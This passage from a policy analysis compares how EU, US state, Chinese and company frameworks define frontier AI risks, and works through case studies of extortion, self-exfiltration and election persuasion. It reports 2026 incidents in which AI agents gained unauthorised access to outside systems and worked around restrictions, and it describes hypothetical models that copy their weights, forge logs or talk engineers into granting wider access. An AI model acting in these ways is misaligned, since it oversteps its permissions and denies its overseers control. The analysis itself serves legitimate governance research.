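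Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, saying they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is a defensible reading of the evidence, but it fits poorly with their own description of open models. The EU code defines loss of control partly as being unable to modify or shut down a model, and a developer that has published its weights cannot modify or shut down the copies. If a model tended to resist its users, every copy would have to be found and stopped separately. Tse and colleagues raise a similar concern when they warn that a flaw such as "the ability to game post-deployment monitoring" could spread through many products, but they class it as an accident risk. They promise to add loss of control if new evidence supports doing so.

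### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can do. These promises are mostly about procedure. Like the commitments companies made in Seoul, they do not list specific dangers, whereas the EU code lists four.

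The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, advises companies on managing AI risk. Its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) describes an increasingly global and forward-looking understanding of AI risk, and recommends that companies identify, assess and respond to risks. Two years after the first Western safety frameworks, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) still described a comprehensive plan of action as something the industry urgently needed.

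A Chinese developer can therefore keep its promises without testing whether its models can help with biological weapons. To decide which dangers to look for, it can use TC260's long list or the Shanghai laboratory's short one. Other institutes have their own lists. For example, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, presents a separate set of tests for frontier risks.

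### Content as a safety risk

"Information and content safety" is the first application risk in version 1.0. TC260 includes false information, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement under this heading, and says they threaten people's lives and property, national security and "ideological security". Ideological security, which means protecting the political ideas on which the Communist Party's rule depends, has no equivalent in the standard list.

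An answer can be a content security risk just because the law forbids it, whereas harmful manipulation requires that somebody's beliefs or behaviour be distorted. For example, if a chatbot gives a student in Beijing an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, its provider has a serious compliance problem. Content security also covers material that most governments would want a model to refuse to produce, such as instructions for fraud, so not all of it is censorship.

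Chinese drafters also describe technical problems in terms of content. In version 3.0, TC260 explains that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information. TC260 also says that attackers who get past a model's safeguards make it output illegal information. Western researchers use "alignment" mainly for whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. If a Chinese company reported good alignment results after testing mostly for forbidden content, a foreign reader could easily take them as evidence about loss of control.

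Officials try to shape models' training data as well as their output. Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese policy documents, links to his account of a national collection of Chinese internet text for training models, now in its fourth edition. He says its purpose is to keep the data "ideologically pure" and to improve how well AI works in Chinese.

One reason Chinese authors give for listing content as a safety risk is sovereignty. In its entry on cognitive warfare, TC260 warns that AI-made falsehoods could interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and that automated accounts could gain "discourse power" and set the agenda online. Sheehan and Singer, as outside observers, attribute the inclusion of content to the Party's fear of losing control of the information environment. They say the Party also fears uncontrollable AI, partly because the Party couldn't control it either.

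Another reason is that the harm is already happening. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, written mostly by Chinese institutes for the World Internet Conference with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, ranks information integrity among the three most pressing areas, along with crime and failures of critical systems. It puts catastrophic risks in a separate area and says the conditions that could trigger them are still poorly understood. For catastrophic risks, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down, which is similar to what the EU code requires.

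This second argument is a good reason to deal promptly with fraud and fabricated news, and it would apply equally well in Europe or America. It doesn't justify restricting accurate political information, because the harm it relies on comes from falsehood. Nor does it explain why China has made its content rules binding but left its measures against weapons misuse and loss of control as advice, even though the same report says safeguards must be in place before a model is released when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

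## How closely the lists match when applied to cases

The lists agree much more on which risks to name than on which cases count. European, American and Chinese drafters all included cyberattacks, but if a gang used an AI agent under its supervision to extort a billion dollars, the extortion would fall under the EU code and probably outside the definition in three American states. A developer whose model copied itself to an outside server would have five days to report it to the EU's AI Office, but might never have to report it to California.

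### The definitions side by side

The table takes its wording from AGORA's copies of SB 53 and the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. California, New York and Illinois share a column because their definitions are nearly identical. The Chinese column covers version 2.0 of TC260's framework, the version closest in date to the other texts.

| | EU code | California, New York and Illinois | China's Framework 2.0 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
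|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents of all four kinds | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon of any of the four kinds | Spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Biological and chemical weapons only |
| Cyber | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Use of AI in attacks | Use of AI in attacks |
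| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades its developer's or user's control | AI escapes human control | Regaining control is impossible or extremely costly |
| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Not listed | "Cognitive warfare", in version 1.0's term | Influence and manipulation |
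| Harm threshold | No number; the impact on the EU market must be significant | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No number; five levels of risk | None |
| Causal link | The model "enables" the harm; loss of control is itself the failure | The developer's work "materially contributes", and the model does one of the listed things | None specified | None specified |
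| Open or closed | Open: four fixed risks and a compulsory search for others | Closed | Open: a long catalogue that TC260 revises yearly | Open: the writers choose the categories for each edition |

Most of the disagreements below come from the differences shown in the row on causal links, especially for cyberattacks, where the EU code covers help for human attackers and the state laws don't.

### A measure of overlap

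The Jaccard index compares two lists by dividing the number of categories they share by the number that appear on at least one of them. It runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. The EU code specifies four risks, and SB 53 can also be read as having four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crime and loss of control.

| Counting rule | On both lists | On only one list | Overlap |
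|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the labels | CBRN, cyber, loss of control | Manipulation, autonomous crime | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Count autonomous crime as loss of control | CBRN, cyber, loss of control | Manipulation | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Separate human-directed cyberattacks from autonomous ones | CBRN, loss of control | Manipulation, autonomous crime, human-directed attacks, autonomous attacks | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Every row uses the same documents, but the result ranges from a third to three-quarters depending on the rule. Each rule is defensible. An agent that steals while nobody is watching looks like a case of lost control, unless its owner told it to steal and then left it unsupervised.

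The lowest figure depends on reading the EU's cyber entry as covering only attacks that people direct. The entry mentions "malicious actors", but it also mentions automation and doesn't require a person to be in charge. If it covers autonomous attacks too, the two lists also share those, and the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5, which is probably the fairest figure for this pair.

A long list scores low against a short one even when it covers every item on the short one. If all four EU risks have a counterpart among the 26 in TC260's first framework, the overlap is still only 4/26, or 0.15. On the same assumption, the overlap with the eight categories of the 2026 International AI Safety Report is 4/8, or 0.5. The three state laws score 1.0 against one another. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers estimate those states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

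The index also gives every category the same weight, so leaving out biological weapons would lower the score no more than leaving out autonomous theft. A claim that two lists are "75% the same" means little unless the counting rule is stated, and someone who wanted to show convergence or divergence could choose a rule that gives that result.

### A billion-dollar extortion campaign

In each of the next three cases, a large developer has trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and has signed the EU code. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above that threshold in May 2026, and around fifteen more between it and the EU's threshold of 10^25. The count probably misses models whose developers disclose little about training. The state laws don't apply to any model between the two thresholds.

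Suppose a gang tells an AI agent to break into companies and lock their records. The agent finds its own way in. The gang chooses the victims, reads the agent's progress reports every evening and negotiates the ransoms. Over six weeks, 300 companies lose a total of $1.4 billion.

The EU code classes this as cyber offence because the attacks are large-scale and fairly sophisticated, and a gang with modest skills could not have managed them alone. The developer should have assessed this risk before release. Once it learns of its model's involvement, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

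The campaign fits California's definition badly. The definition covers cyberattacks and extortion only when they happen without "meaningful human oversight", and the gang's evening reviews look like such oversight. The damage must also come from a single incident, and the developer could argue that there were 300 incidents. The clause on evading the control of the "developer or user" is also a poor fit, because it is more natural to say that the gang got past the safeguards and the agent obeyed the gang. A state lawyer could still argue that the agent evaded its developer's control by doing things the developer had presumably trained it to refuse.

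The developer still can't ignore the danger, because the definition depends on foreseeable risk rather than on how one gang behaved. If the model could run such a campaign alone, somebody might well let it, and the developer can't know before release how closely criminals will supervise their agents. The model may therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if a single unsupervised attack could do more than $1 billion in damage. The gang's own campaign would probably still not be a reportable incident, because the definition excludes harm caused in that way.

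The supervision makes no difference to the other two documents, which both cover criminals' use of AI.

### A model that copies itself

Suppose a model under test copies its weights to a rented server. Engineers notice nine hours later, delete the copy and find no damage.

Under the EU code, the developer should already have assessed this risk as a form of loss of control. It must also report the event within five days, because the code counts "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission's glossary defines this term to include transfers by the model itself, and lists such a model among "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

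If the model had tried and failed to reach its weights, the event would probably be a "near miss", which the glossary defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The developer must take them into account when it next looks for systemic risks, and must reassess its safety framework if they suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable.

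The model's conduct is on California's list because it evaded its developer's control. Whether it posed a catastrophic risk depends on what the copy could foreseeably have done next. A model that can disable a chemical plant's safety systems might kill more than 50 people from that server, while one that is good only at writing advertisements would not.

If a model copied itself and nobody was hurt, only the clause on deceiving the developer could require an incident report. That clause might cover a model that forged the server logs to hide its copy, but it would not cover one that copied itself openly, even though the copy would be just as dangerous.

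The event would not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report, because the engineers regained control quickly and with little effort. TC260's framework lists self-copying among the things an uncontrollable AI might do, but does not require anyone to report it.

### Covert persuasion before an election

In the last case, a consultancy uses a model to run 40,000 fake accounts. In the month before a national election, it uses the accounts to hold long private conversations with three million voters, who don't know that a machine is writing.

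This is close to a textbook example of what the EU calls harmful manipulation, because it targets many people through repeated conversations and influences them in ways they can't reasonably detect. The developer has to assess the risk even if no one has ever run such a campaign.

The developer's duty to report the campaign is much less clear. The code does not include a distorted election among the harms that companies must report. The duty would apply only if the developer concluded that the campaign broke an EU law protecting fundamental rights, perhaps because the consultancy misused voters' personal data. The developer would then have 15 days to report it, and that deadline might fall after polling day.

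Under the state laws, the campaign is neither a catastrophic risk nor an incident, because persuading voters is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The definition mentions "theft by false pretense", so it could cover an unsupervised agent that persuaded the same voters to donate to a fake candidate, but only if the agent took more than $1 billion.

The other two documents include the subject but set no minimum level of harm. China's binding content rules would also apply to a campaign aimed at the domestic public.

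### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. It found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and later found a fourth from January, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe.

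*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes milder events. Claude had worked around restrictions and taken actions it should not have taken on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

The table applies the definitions to both sets of events.

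| | Access to outside systems | Unintended actions reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| EU: specified risk? | Evidence of possible loss of control; probably too small for cyber offence | Not clearly, but the behaviour is a listed source of risk |
| EU: reportable incident? | Probably, if the AI Act reaches testing | Probably not |
| California: catastrophic risk? | The conduct fits; the developer must judge whether harm on the required scale was foreseeable | Some conduct may fit, but the harm was far too small |
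| California: reportable incident? | Probably not, unless a model deceived its developer | Probably not |
| New York and Illinois | Same definitions, but not yet in force | Same definitions, but not yet in force |
| China | Listed; the framework creates no duty to report | Listed; the framework creates no duty to report |

The EU code requires a report on a "serious" cybersecurity breach but doesn't define "serious". Unauthorised access to several organisations should qualify, since the code lists cyberattacks and covers breaches that a model led to only indirectly. The developer has five days to report after becoming aware that its model was involved. Anthropic identified the January incident in August, so a report made then could have been on time.

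The incidents are harder to match to a specified risk. An attack with only a handful of victims is not large-scale. Loss of control fits OpenAI's agent, which escaped its test environment, better than it fits Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's tests, people had left the connection open by mistake, and the models were doing much the kind of work the test called for, but against real targets.

The European Commission's inquiries may settle some of this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Its questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor people's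 use of their models. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers say the exemption covers testing, and these incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

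The code supports the Commission here, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't widen the law behind it. It looks safer for the Commission to argue more narrowly that it can examine the risk assessment a company must make when it puts the same model or a similar one on the market. Under the code, that assessment must consider earlier incidents and near misses, so the Commission wouldn't have to claim authority over the test itself.

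California's SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, and the summer incidents match its list of conduct surprisingly well. The models carried out cyberattacks. Anthropic found its models' attacks only by searching old transcripts, so it is hard to argue that anyone was meaningfully supervising them. But nothing in the companies' disclosures suggests injuries or a billion dollars in damage, which again leaves only the clause on deception. The law's exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply, because these tests were meant to measure hacking. The clause still covers only models that deceive their developer. Anthropic's models had received false information about where they were, which is different from deceiving Anthropic, and OpenAI's agent would have qualified only if it had deceived the company as well as escaped.

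The incidents should still affect the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders are unlikely to see them.

Of all the items on the lists, "lawlessness" best describes the October events. The EU code's appendix includes it among the tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's protected interests. A company has to consider this tendency when it looks for risks, even if no single episode is serious enough to report. Under SB 53, accessing data without paying the required fee might count as theft if a person did it, but the amount would be trivial compared with $1 billion. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, although SB 53 did not require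 it to.

The International AI Safety Report has no heading that fits the summer incidents well. Nobody was using the agents maliciously, and regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly for the companies. The closest heading is reliability, which mostly covers ordinary errors. TC260 adapted faster, and version 3.0 of its framework already mentions such escapes.

### Agreement on how, disagreement on what

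CSIS compared nine frameworks and concluded that they agree on how to govern a model but differ on what to govern. Four duties recur in nearly the same form: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The frameworks differ on which businesses have duties, which models they cover, which risks matter and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

The election case supports this finding. A developer would follow much the same steps in the EU and California, but only the EU assessment would have to cover persuasion.

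The extortion case suggests that the lists disagree more than CSIS's account implies. CSIS describes roughly a shared core that includes cyberattacks, to which the EU adds risks to society, though it notes that the American bills concern attacks with limited human control. A cyberattack supervised by a person is on the EU's list but probably not on the states', so the lists differ even within the core.

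There is also less agreement on "how" than the four duties suggest. CSIS treats incident reporting as a common measure with varying deadlines. But in the case of the model that copied itself, California's reporting period might never begin, so the length of the deadline hardly matters.

The three American states that have enacted frontier AI laws now define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. They differ more on how to govern it, since only Illinois will require a yearly independent audit. CSIS's analysis, which ran through June 2026, found that states, too, disagreed on key definitions, but it also included the vetoed SB 1047 and bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

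## Manipulation, the category most often left out

Every company that signs the safety chapter of the EU code must assess harmful manipulation, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois omit it. OpenAI began tracking persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe in 2023 and stopped in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Experiments show fairly clearly that a conversation with a model can change people's minds, but it is much less clear that this has caused harm on the scale of the other three categories.

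### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and disinformation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the other person can examine. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief. Disinformation usually refers to the message itself, false content that someone spreads on purpose.

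Suppose a chatbot is trying to get a retired teacher to vote against a hospital tax. If it tells her accurately what the tax would cost her, it is using rational persuasion. If it invents a higher figure, it is deceiving her, and a campaign that knowingly publishes that figure is spreading disinformation. The chatbot manipulates her if it keeps returning to the true story of one pensioner who lost her home, until the teacher is too frightened to ask how often that happens. A fact-checker would miss this because every statement is true.

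Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to decide for herself. It does "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves her worse off. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act depends on outcomes. It bans certain manipulative AI practices only where significant harm results or is likely.

It also matters who is doing the persuading. People may use a model to sway others, as when a consultancy runs thousands of fake accounts. A model may sway its own users, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that kept them talking. Or it may sway the people who oversee it, by convincing an engineer that it needs wider permissions. A developer can cut off the consultancy's access, but that doesn't stop a model from manipulating people without being told to.

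### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI included persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 because models could make persuasive content almost free. A "low" model would be about as persuasive as a poor article, and a "medium" one would match a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "high" model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

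The upper levels of OpenAI's persuasion scale are vivid but hard to test, because no experiment can compare a model with the leader of a mass movement. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024, one step below the level that would have blocked its release. The timing is the only evidence that this rating led to the category's removal.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in April 2025. The framework now covered only severe harm, on the scale of thousands of casualties, and OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of its five criteria they failed. The most likely are severity and the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to undo, because a country can sometimes rerun a corrupted election. The 2023 version had a looser standard that included severe harm to "many individuals".

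In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and pointed to its support for state bills on tracing the origin of AI-made content. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

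In 2023, the old category included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The 2025 framework moved deception into a research category on undermining safeguards, and social engineering into one on long-range autonomy. OpenAI studies these areas without setting the thresholds it uses for tracked risks. The main thing it stopped tracking was therefore a model's ability to influence the general public.

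The EU code brought the subject back. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators includes harmful manipulation, but defines it as distortion of human "behavior" and leaves out the EU's reference to beliefs. Its examples are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but is still in the "early stages" of an approach to manipulation. The code requires the same analysis for all four, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for more.

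### Google DeepMind adds it, and Anthropic stays in between

Google DeepMind announced its threshold in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for manipulation. Google had signed the EU code that summer, which may have encouraged the change, but Flynn and colleagues do not mention it.

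A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important settings and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale as a result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and, unlike for CBRN, has not set a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. It also advises against costly extra security for such a model's weights, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI used a similar argument about society's role to justify leaving persuasion out of its own list.

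Anthropic's position is closer to OpenAI's, because it sets tiers for manipulation only in the document it wrote for regulators. Its usage policy prohibits influence operations and election interference. In a persuasion experiment Anthropic ran in 2024, arguments written by Claude 3 Opus changed people's views about as much as arguments written by humans.

The next table shows what each instrument covers, depending on who is doing the persuading.

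| Instrument | A person uses a model to sway others | A model sways its own users | A model sways its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Specified risk | Same risk, if the distortion is "strategic" | Possible cause of loss of control |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not listed | Not listed | Only as a way of evading control; some deception is reportable |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
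| TC260's frameworks | Cognitive warfare | Emotional dependence | Deceiving testers, in version 3.0 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Removed in 2025 | Removed in 2025 | Research category |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Exploratory threshold | Only if someone misuses the model | Threshold for stealth |
| Anthropic's main policy | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold for misaligned systems |

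Most of the instruments cover the last column in some form, so they differ mainly on whether to cover manipulation of the public. Like the EU, the Shanghai AI Laboratory covers it, and its framework has a red line for large-scale persuasion and manipulation.

### What the experiments measured

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 adults in Britain and used 19 models to argue with them about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the most persuasive set-up moved ratings by about 16 points on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved ratings 41% further than reading a short persuasive message did, and talking with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

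Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and a good prompt by up to 27%. Using participants' personal information added less than a point. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the main influence was the amount of factual material in the model's answers. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a model trained to persuade may overwhelm people with claims that are partly wrong.

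Other experiments found that personal information helped more. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. With basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile worked better than generic ones, and suggest that researchers may disagree partly because they define personalisation differently. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, building a threshold around personal targeting would be unwise, because the most persuasive model may not need it.

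Persuading people about candidates seems harder than persuading them about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a model that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

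None of these studies was designed to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model for at least five exchanges. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead, so the comparison measures the effect of conversation relative to reading biased material.

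The researchers then offered participants choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus of about $3 to support a campaign group. The group did not exist, and the researchers told them so afterwards.

| Subject | Main result compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed beliefs more and won more commitments such as petition signatures; the manipulative instructions made no significant difference |
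| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to invest their bonus; the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held |
| Health | The manipulative version reversed more preferences; the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them |

The policy result is the most revealing because more than tripling the share of replies with manipulative tactics did not make the model significantly more persuasive. A separate AI model checked the transcripts for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had been told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had not. Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy" because it does not distinguish between participants who gave in to pressure and those who accepted a good argument.

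Results from one country may not apply in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A company that tested only British and American users would have had a poor idea of how the model affected Indian users.

These were also short text conversations with paid volunteers, and the researchers measured beliefs and choices immediately afterwards. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that laboratory behaviour does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. She says Google DeepMind is still working out how to test deeply held beliefs ethically, and plans to study audio, video, images and agents. None of the experiments described here covers someone who talks to the same companion app every night for a year, where one might expect the largest effects.

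### How close the models are to a threshold

Google used an early version of this method to decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. In a test with 610 people in Britain, the model influenced beliefs and behaviour more than information cards did on most measures, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. Google concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold but published no figure for that threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the model was. Google has since released more capable models, including the one assessed in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

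A model's willingness to persuade is separate from its skill at persuading. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request without being jailbroken. Google was the only one of the three companies with a manipulation threshold in its main framework, yet it had released the most compliant model. A threshold based on effectiveness does not require a developer to make its model refuse if the model is below the threshold.

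### Evidence from real campaigns

Real influence operations have so far been less impressive than the experiments. In May 2024 OpenAI reported shutting down five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. None scored above 2 on a six-point impact scale, meaning their posts had not spread into genuine communities.

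This evidence is biased, because investigators can count only the operations they find, and clumsy ones are easier to find. Most of it also comes from companies describing misuse of their own products. But a campaign that changed millions of votes would probably leave some trace in polling or on social media, so the lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that no such campaign has happened.

Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after allegations that a pro-Russian campaign had used TikTok to influence voters. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* uses the case to argue that a model's developer would struggle to decide whether election manipulation had taken place. The allegations were mainly about a social media platform, so the case is better evidence of the harm a disputed election can do to a country than of what AI models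 can do.

### The case for including it

Scale is the usual reason for treating manipulation as a frontier risk. A campaign once needed thousands of trained volunteers to hold long conversations with voters, but a model can now hold them for very little money. Suppose 10 million people vote, a campaign reaches 500,000 of them, and 3% of those switch from one leading candidate to the other. Those 15,000 people change the margin by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. This would decide only a very close election, though a campaign could target close races.

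Sceptics reply that getting half a million people to talk is the hard part. The experiments paid their participants, whereas most voters would ignore a stranger's message. This objection applies well to a campaign with fake accounts, but less well to a government or company that controls an assistant people already use every day.

Supporters also argue that damage to elections is grave enough to count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, a view close to that of Shevlane and colleagues (2023). One reply is that a country can hold a new election, as Romania did. But it will do so only if someone notices the manipulation in time, which covert persuasion is designed to prevent.

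Manipulation can also lead to loss of control, because a model that can talk an engineer into giving it more access does not have to break any security system. Most instruments already deal with this under loss of control, but tests for loss of control tend to look for stealth and technical skill rather than persuasion. OpenAI's old "critical" level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their interests, which would have included OpenAI's own staff as well as voters. When the company removed the scale, it also stopped tracking how close its models were to that ability.

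### The case against, and the replies

Any threshold for manipulation would be somewhat arbitrary, as California's threshold of 50 casualties is. Critics say nobody knows where to set it, because persuasion is a matter of degree and everyone from advertisers to doctors does it. However, most frameworks have no agreed number for "severe" harm from a biological weapon either, and the effect of a conversation is much easier to measure safely. A developer could announce in advance what difference would cross the threshold, then compare its model with professional canvassers and follow participants for a month.

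Attribution is a more serious difficulty. A voter may change her mind because of a chatbot, her sister or the price of petrol, and she may not know which. This makes it hard to report incidents or assign blame after an election. The difficulty matters much less before release, when a developer can choose at random which people talk with the model and compare them with those who don't.

Another objection is that models add little to what television, social media and human propagandists can already do. The comparison with written messages suggests that conversation does add something, but neither those messages nor Google DeepMind's cards are the best that existing media can offer. The uplift depends on the user, as it does for weapons. A state that already employs hundreds of propagandists would mostly save money, while a small extremist group might gain an ability it never had. A good threshold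 would therefore specify which users it covers.

The worry about free expression is harder to answer. A developer required to make its model less persuasive may find it easiest to have the model refuse to argue for unpopular opinions. A campaigner with a speech impairment who uses a model to put her case to the council would lose more than a party with a team of writers. Defenders of the category can reply that rules should focus on fake identities, fabricated evidence and concealed goals, whatever opinion the model is defending. That reply works for rules about conduct, but not for a limit on how persuasive a model may be. The evidence suggests that models persuade largely by supplying information, so such a limit would also restrict good, honest arguments.

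OpenAI prefers instead to rely on usage rules and on monitoring after release. This makes sense for influence operations, which show up in patterns such as hundreds of linked accounts but may not show up in any single answer. It fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer see what people do with the copies. It also offers little protection when the model itself, or the company running it, is manipulating people. A company can both test and monitor, and knowing how persuasive its model is helps it decide how closely to monitor use.

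On balance, the evidence supports requiring developers to measure how persuasive their models are and publish the results. The evidence for blocking a model's release because of a high score is much weaker.

### Three legal traditions

In the United States, legislators who regulate manipulation risk having their laws struck down, because the First Amendment strongly protects political persuasion. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Disclosure requirements can be vulnerable too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation. If SB 53 required developers to publish their policies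 on political manipulation, developers could bring a similar challenge.

These rulings may have discouraged legislators from adding manipulation to SB 53, but they cannot be the original reason for leaving it out. SB 1047, the source of most of the later definition, omitted persuasion when Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024, before either decision. Federal policy has since moved further from the subject. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told officials to remove references to misinformation from the government's guide to managing AI risk.

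EU law also protects free expression, but it allows proportionate limits and gives weight to the rights of the person being persuaded, including freedom of thought and data protection. The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate, so a similar duty for model developers was a smaller step for the EU than it would have been for California. Regulators still have to respect free expression when they enforce this duty. If the AI Office pressed a company to make its model avoid a contested political subject, the company could argue that the demand was disproportionate.

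China's content rules shift the category towards protecting political order. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise society must pass a security assessment. The wording resembles the EU's concern with influence over large populations, but a chatbot that steered users towards the official view could pass the assessment even if the steering was hidden.

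An international definition of manipulating the public looks unlikely because it would have to reconcile these differences. A narrower agreement on models that deceive their own testers and operators should be easier, because a government can prohibit such deception without deciding which political arguments its citizens may hear.

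## How the list spread between jurisdictions

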